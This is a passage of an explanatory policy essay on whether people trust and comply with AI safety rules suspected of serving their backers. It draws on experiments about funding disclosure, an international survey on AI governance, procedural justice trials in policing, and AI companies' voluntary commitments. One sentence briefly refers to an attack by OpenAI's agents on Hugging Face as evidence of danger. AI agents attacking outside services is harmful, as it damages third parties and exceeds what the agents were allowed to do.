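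The doctors' suspicion may have been reasonable. The Incidental Economist's article points out that some faults don't show in a summary, such as withheld data or unfavourable trials that the company never published. If these faults are more common in industry research, a careful reader should trust it less even when the visible methods are excellent, though nobody knows how much less. An AI company's test results have the same problem, because a reader can check the tests the company describes but not the ones it left out.

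A more serious problem is that the doctors knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions. Some may have rated the industry-funded trials lower because they thought a good doctor should.

Two European teams hid the purpose of their experiments, and neither found a clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real industry-funded trials. The team randomly varied whether the summary omitted the funding, named the company, or named the company and listed the authors' financial ties to it. Compared with omitting the funding, naming the company raised confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while naming the company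 and listing the ties lowered it by 0.4. Both differences could easily be due to chance. But the team designed the study to detect only a large effect, and the results are compatible with the fuller disclosure lowering confidence by as much as 1.3 points.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge a trial of an invented drug for psychosis. The trial summaries varied at random in whether they disclosed industry funding and whether the new drug beat an established one. On a scale from 1 to 10, the psychiatrists rated credibility at an average of 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

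The same psychiatrists gave an average score of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. They knew about the problem but did not take it into account when judging the trial in front of them. A poll that finds widespread distrust of AI companies may likewise be a poor guide to how people will judge a particular report or rule.

The psychiatrists rated the trial 0.81 points less credible when its result favored the new drug. Tijdink and colleagues found that the disclosure made no more difference to the credibility of a favorable result than to that of a disappointing one. If the psychiatrists had reasoned like the people who judged the lawyer, they would have found a disappointing result especially convincing when it came from a company that wanted to sell the drug.

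The results may conflict because people discount a source with a stake in the outcome mainly when something draws their attention to that stake. Kesselheim's doctors knew the study was about funding, and each saw several funding statements side by side. The French and Dutch doctors read one summary and may have paid little attention to the funding. If so, a company's name on an AI safety report might do little to harm the report's credibility until somebody like Sacks tells people to think about motives. This explanation remains a guess because the experiments also differed in country, specialty and wording.

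### Choosing between rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI rules themselves. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented proposals that differ in several randomly chosen features at once. The survey took place in December 2025 and included 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

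Each proposal had a goal (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). For example, a participant might have to choose between a national safety rule written by a government and an international innovation rule written by companies. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features were assigned at random, the safety proposals had the same mix of authors and levels as the innovation proposals, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, the goal must have been the reason.

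People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. But in about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same goal, so the goal could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

People clearly preferred proposals aimed at safety to those aimed at innovation, but not overwhelmingly. They also chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position mattered nearly as much as its goal. This doesn't distort the results, because safety and innovation proposals came first equally often. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance.

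The preference for government over company rule-making was only about a quarter as large, at roughly 3 points. It was held by people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. When the rules were about the workplace, people across the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference either.

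The 3-point average may overstate people's preference for government. The preference was about 4 points stronger in the second topic people considered, and about 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first, so they must have had hardly any preference in the first. Many people who tell pollsters that they distrust AI companies may therefore not mind much if companies wrote a rule.

The experiment comes close to testing whether people see safety as a pretext. If people thought technology companies used safety as a pretext, a safety goal should have made a government's proposal much more attractive but done little for a company's. The safety goal helped government proposals only 1.3 points more than company proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. A more detailed analysis put the difference at 2.3 points for national rules, which is less likely to be due to chance but still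 small compared with the overall preference for safety.

However, this is weak evidence that people trust companies' motives, because the proposals stated each rule's purpose as a fact. Anyone who read that a rule was meant to protect people from AI had no reason to wonder whether it was really meant to shut out competitors. This wording made sense for Lundgren and Tallberg, who wanted to know which goals people prefer. But the survey didn't test whether people believe the stated goal, which they may doubt when a rule is called a pretext.

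Before the experiment, participants also rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.28 out of 7. Those who trusted technology companies were about as likely to agree as those who didn't, and trust in government made no clear difference either. Bullock and colleagues, however, found that both kinds of trust were linked to support for slowing AI down. The results may differ because people can agree that AI needs some regulation while imagining very different rules.

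### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied the alleged motive behind an AI safety rule. One that did could describe a single rule to everybody, for example a duty to have an outside laboratory test the most capable models before release. Everyone would also learn that a leading AI company supports the rule and says it would protect the public. Chance would then put each person in one of four groups:

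- The first group would read nothing more.
- The second would read an accusation that the company wants to hold back smaller rivals.
- The third would read an accusation that officials want more power over the industry.
- The fourth would read the company's own admission that it expects to benefit, followed by the same accusation as the second group.

The difference between the first two groups would show how much an accusation of protecting incumbents reduces support, and the third group's answers would show whether people react differently to an accusation against the state. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether admitting self-interest in advance weakens the accusation's effect. The questions about the company and the rule should be separate, because an accusation might ruin the company's reputation without changing support for the rule.

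The experiment would need far more people than the early Dutch ones. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, each group needs about 21/d² people. A difference of 0.2, which would be politically important if it lasted, requires about 525 people per group, or 2,100 across four groups. This total is close to the number Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in each country. Terwel's third study had about 17 people per group and could reliably detect only differences larger than 1.1 standard deviations.

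Half of each group, again chosen at random, could first read about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The accusation should do less damage among them, because the attack is evidence of danger that doesn't depend on the company's word. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the damage would require about four times as many people.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the results from energy and medicine are only a rough guide. An oil company that invests in carbon capture for profit spends its own money, and the profit need not hurt anyone, but an AI company that admits a rule would hold back its rivals concedes much of what its critics allege. Its honesty about its motive might therefore protect trust less than the oil company's did, or even increase opposition to the rule.

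The medical experiments are most relevant to an AI company's claims about danger, which outsiders often can't check. They are less relevant to the rule itself, because anyone can read its text without relying on the company. The missing experiment could also test whether suspicious people distinguish between the claims and the rule.

Real accusations also come from people with known allegiances. In the studies of carbon storage and drug trials, participants had to become suspicious on their own, without encouragement from anyone with a rival interest. Americans who hear Sacks accuse Anthropic may simply be siding with or against the administration he served. An experiment could therefore show half its participants the accusation without saying who made it.

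Participants in these experiments answered questions soon after reading a short text, and no company had to comply with any rules. Someone who rates a rule poorly may still follow it, so researchers need field trials and records of actual behaviour to learn when people comply.

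## Studies of compliance: when people and companies accept a rule

Most research on why people obey authorities they may not trust is about the police. Much of it tests an idea from Tom Tyler's 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, quote its premise that people who see legal authorities as legitimate break fewer laws because "they believe that they ought to follow them, regardless of potential for punishment".

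Tyler thought this belief comes largely from procedural justice. Suppose a police officer stops a driver, explains why, listens to her and treats her politely. On Tyler's account, she becomes more convinced that the police have the right to enforce traffic law, and so more likely to keep to the speed limit when no officer is watching. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (Tyler, 2015) contrasts this approach with decades of relying mainly on punishment, which failed to win public trust.

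If companies respond to fair procedure in the same way, an AI regulator might get a suspicious developer to cooperate without first proving that its own motives are pure. That depends on whether fair procedure changes what people believe, and whether the belief changes what they do.

### How closely fairness, legitimacy and compliance go together

Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, combined 64 studies covering about 112,000 people. People who thought the authorities were fair also tended to think them legitimate, with a correlation of 0.47. Both beliefs were much more weakly correlated with compliance, at 0.14 for legitimacy and 0.10 for fairness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 22% for fairness and legitimacy but only 2% for legitimacy and compliance.

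Even the 0.47 may overstate the support for the theory. Many of the studies included trust in the police or courts in their measure of legitimacy, and most measured fairness and legitimacy in the same survey. Someone who simply likes the police will give favourable answers to both sets of questions.

Studies that followed people over time are more useful, though Walters and Bolger found only a few. The correlation between legitimacy and compliance in these studies was 0.23, or 0.19 after a correction for possible unpublished results. Perceived fairness had no separate link with compliance once Walters and Bolger accounted for legitimacy, which fits Tyler's theory that fairness works by changing beliefs about legitimacy. But someone whose perception of fairness was one standard deviation higher would, through legitimacy, be only about 0.07 standard deviations more compliant (0.32 × 0.22).

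The link between legitimacy and compliance also varied by country. In a 2010 European survey, it was 0.17 in Ireland and Spain and almost zero in Bulgaria and Ukraine. The link was stronger in studies of the police than in studies that included courts or other bodies, so there is little reason to expect it to be stronger for an AI regulator than for the police.

These correlations do not prove that fair treatment causes compliance. In an exchange in the Annual Review of Law and Social Science (2017), Nagin and Telep argued that nobody had shown that changing how officials treat people changes whether those people obey the law. Tyler replied that research in psychology and management made the theory plausible enough to act on, but agreed that little research of this kind had been done on policing.

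Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, explains that the correlations could mislead if people who already regard the police as legitimate judge the same treatment to be fairer than others do. Walters found signs of this in an earlier study of 1,142 young offenders. Their beliefs about legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but their views of fairness at 18 did not predict their later beliefs about legitimacy. Similarly, a developer convinced that an agency serves its rivals may dismiss even a well-run consultation as a sham.

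Nagin and Telep's deeper objection is that people form their opinions of the law over a lifetime, through family, community and history, so one polite encounter is unlikely to change them much. They also doubt that better treatment would reduce violence and theft, because nearly everyone already accepts the laws against those. An AI safety rule has no such history behind it. Opinions about it may therefore be easier to change, though no study has tested this. (Nagin and Telep still want the police to treat people fairly, because they think fair treatment is valuable whether or not it reduces crime.)

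### Two trials at the roadside

Between December 2009 and June 2010, police in Queensland, Australia, stopped drivers at 60 roadblocks to test their breath for alcohol. Mazerolle, Bennett, Antrobus and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, chose 30 of the roadblocks at random for a longer conversation. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, an entry in a US government database, officers there told drivers that the stop was random, explained their concern about drunk driving, asked for suggestions about policing, and thanked them. At the other 30, officers gave only brief instructions, and the test took less than 20 seconds.

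Drivers who had the longer conversation thought the police were fairer than other drivers did, and their satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. They were also slightly more likely to say they had done what the officer told them, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. If the compliance scores followed a bell curve, the average driver in this group would have scored higher than about 53% of the others, compared with 50% if the longer conversation had made no difference.

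Obeying an officer at a roadblock is weak evidence that drivers see the police as legitimate, since most people probably obey whatever they think of the police. The researchers did not check whether the drivers later drove drunk. They asked whether the stop had changed the drivers' views of the police, but not whether those views had improved or worsened. After the longer conversation, 17.4% said their views had changed, compared with 12.5% after the usual one. Only 13% of the drivers returned the survey.

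In *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried to repeat the experiment in Scotland during a road safety campaign in December 2013 and January 2014. They sorted the country's 20 road policing units into ten similar pairs and randomly chose one unit from each. After a week of normal work, officers in the chosen units received a card listing points to cover, such as the reason for the stop, and a leaflet to give to drivers. The other units carried on as before.

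Drivers' ratings of how fairly the police had treated them rose by 0.14 on the researchers' scale in the units that carried on as before, and fell by 0.04 in the units with the cards and leaflets. Satisfaction rose by 0.12 in the first group and fell by 0.09 in the second. These gaps met only a lenient statistical standard, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The researchers found no clear effect on general trust in the police or on police legitimacy. Only 816 of the 12,431 drivers who received a questionnaire returned it, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

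One likely reason for the difference is that Scottish officers already did much of what the card asked. They could not test drivers' breath at random, so they usually had to explain why they had stopped someone and talk to the driver while checking the car. More than 80% of the drivers who replied already gave favourable answers about the officers. The extra points on the card may have made the conversations longer or more stilted.

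*Where did it all go wrong?* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2016) describes nine group interviews that the researchers held with officers to find out more. Many officers had misunderstood what the trial was for. The government had merged Scotland's eight police forces into one that April, and officers who felt that their organisation treated them unfairly did not always follow the instructions. Their resentment may also have affected how they spoke to drivers. The leaflet is a less likely cause, because 89% of the drivers who remembered receiving it thought the officer was doing the right thing, compared with 60% of the 20 who did not remember receiving it.

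If this explanation is right, the Scottish trial partly supports the theory it seemed to contradict, because the officers resisted a rule their superiors had imposed. But the researchers already knew the result when they held the interviews, and officers had reason to blame their managers.

Other studies give the theory mixed support. Posch, in a thesis that uses the Scottish data and five online experiments, concludes that fair treatment affects how legitimate people think the police are. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, 2025) reports a trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City in which training improved every measure of procedural justice, so officials can learn to behave differently. But according to Walters and Bolger, a review by Mazerolle and colleagues, *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, found that police programmes of this kind improved cooperation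 and compliance without making the police seem more legitimate. People may cooperate with a polite officer simply because it is pleasant.

### Farmers and taxpayers

A business can treat a fine as one more expense, so its reasons for complying may differ from a driver's. In a 2001 study of Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules, Søren Winter and Peter May distinguished between fear of being caught and fined, a sense of duty, and the wish for other people's approval. They found that duty and the wish for approval mattered as much as fear. Knowledge of the rules also mattered a great deal, so a regulator should not assume that everyone who breaks a rule rejects it.

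A sense of duty differs somewhat from belief in a regulator's legitimacy, because people who agree with a rule's purpose can comply without trusting its backers. A farmer who wants to protect the local river may follow a pollution rule even if he thinks the ministry wrote it to please large farms. An engineer who fears that AI could help someone make a biological weapon might test for that danger even if she thinks the law requiring it favors her company's competitors.

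People who do not share a rule's purpose may be harder to persuade. In the 1990s many Australians joined investment schemes that promised to reduce their tax. The tax office later disallowed the deductions and demanded the money, and many investors refused to pay because they thought it had treated them unfairly. Kristina Murphy studied these disputes and later published research with two colleagues that followed 359 tax offenders over time. Walters and Bolger report that offenders who thought the tax office was less fair also tended to think it less legitimate (a correlation of 0.57), and that those who thought it less legitimate tended to comply less later on (0.22). The correlation between perceived fairness and later compliance was 0.11, close to the 0.13 expected if fairness mattered only through legitimacy (0.57 × 0.22).

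This is still only a weak correlation, but it comes from people who had already clashed with a regulator over money, as some AI developers have. They also had a grievance that developers might share, because the tax office acted only after they had invested. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw models that its customers were already using.

A large company's beliefs about a rule are harder to identify than a farmer's, because a farmer usually makes his own decisions. In an AI company, the chief executive may endorse a law while the engineers who run the tests regard it as paperwork, or the reverse. Senior Scottish officers strongly supported the roadside trial, but their support did not ensure that the officers on the road did what it required.

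### What AI companies have done with their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting the models' parameters from theft. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

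The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what a company had published, so a company that scored zero could still have had good security. But when a company promises to protect its parameters and doesn't disclose how, the public has only its word to rely on, and many people already doubt the industry's motives.

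The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, has more legal weight, because signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The companies that signed may have thought the code was right or wanted an easier way to satisfy regulators.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves, and a vague framework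 is easier to comply with than a precise one, so a high compliance rate might not mean much. One disputed release is not enough evidence to judge how well companies are obeying the law.

High compliance among companies that volunteered would be even weaker evidence that they accept a rule's authority. Suppose 16 companies sign a code that requires a safety plan, and 12 of them already have one. If all 16 comply, the code has changed the behaviour of at most four. Those four may have acted to please customers or to prevent a stricter law. Companies that object to the code can decline to sign, so nobody learns whether they would accept its authority.

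A company's behaviour is better evidence of whether it accepts a rule when it opposed the rule, gains nothing from it and could break it without being caught. The AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signed the code, so Meta's conduct under the Act could reveal more than the conduct of a company that volunteered. But Meta might obey only because it fears a fine. An auditor would learn more by comparing how carefully a company follows a rule where inspectors can check and where they can't.

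### Abiri's three principles

Abiri draws partly on Tyler's work to propose three principles for governing AI in a way people could recognise as legitimate: integration, familiarity and contestation. He is mainly concerned with the public, who are subject to decisions made by AI systems and their developers, but the principles can also apply to developers subject to a regulator's decisions.

Integration means that the rules should come from an institution people already accept as entitled to make them, such as a legislature. Abiri objects that companies now decide how their models treat people around the world, although no public has authorised them to. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to follow a written "constitution". Abiri suggests that a public body could adopt such documents, revise them through a public process and explain its choices.

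He supports this principle mainly with political theory. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment gives it little support, since people only slightly preferred AI rules written by governments to rules written by companies. But the experiment measured which proposals people liked, and someone may dislike a law and still accept that the legislature had the right to pass it.

Familiarity means giving reasons in a form people already know how to use. Abiri recommends plain-language rulebooks, a public record of changes, and a short explanation whenever an important rule changes. Tyler's research links clear explanations to acceptance, though the evidence is mostly correlational. Abiri also warns that openness can reduce trust when it reveals an institution's failings without any prospect of improvement, as happened with the Atomic Energy Commission's hearings on reactor cooling.

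Contestation means people can challenge a decision before an impartial body, by a published deadline and with some chance of getting it changed. The reviewers need access to relevant records, including information about the AI model if the decision depends on it. This principle has the most support from research on procedural justice, which treats being heard as a central part of fairness. But asking a driver for suggestions at a roadblock is very different from letting her appeal, and neither roadside trial tested whether a real right of appeal makes people more willing to obey.

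Abiri's principles also leave a conflict unresolved. A developer will think a regulator fairer if officials meet its experts, listen to its objections and change a draft in response. But a smaller competitor or a suspicious voter may see the same meetings as regulatory capture. Publishing what each side asked for and why officials agreed or refused would help, but some information about dangerous models has to stay secret.

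### When fair procedure hides a bad rule

If fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a rule, a company that has shaped the rule to serve its own interests can use procedure to protect it. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that people in China saw a policy as more legitimate when it was put into legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This was true even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and respected, had a larger effect than legal form alone.

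Abiri calls the corresponding danger in AI "legitimacy-washing", in which a company or government publishes rules that restrain nobody or holds consultations that have no effect. He also discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public debate.

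*The Limits of Procedural Justice* argues that tactics that help the police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. The same applies to an AI regulator's tactics, because officials could learn which phrases calm a suspicious developer without becoming more impartial.

The modest results of the roadside trials give some reassurance on this point. If a friendly conversation barely changes what drivers think of the police, a courteous hearing probably won't make people accept an AI rule they strongly suspect of serving other interests. But those conversations were short, and years of hearings, reports and advisory boards might have more influence.

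The public register of appeals and outcomes that Abiri proposes would make sham procedures easier to detect. For example, an agency might answer every request for changes politely but accept 20 of the 40 from large developers (50%) and only four of the 160 from everyone else (2.5%). Large developers may have sent better requests, since they know more about the technology and can hire more lawyers, so the gap would not prove capture. But outsiders would know which changes to examine, and could check whether each one served the public or only the company that asked for it.
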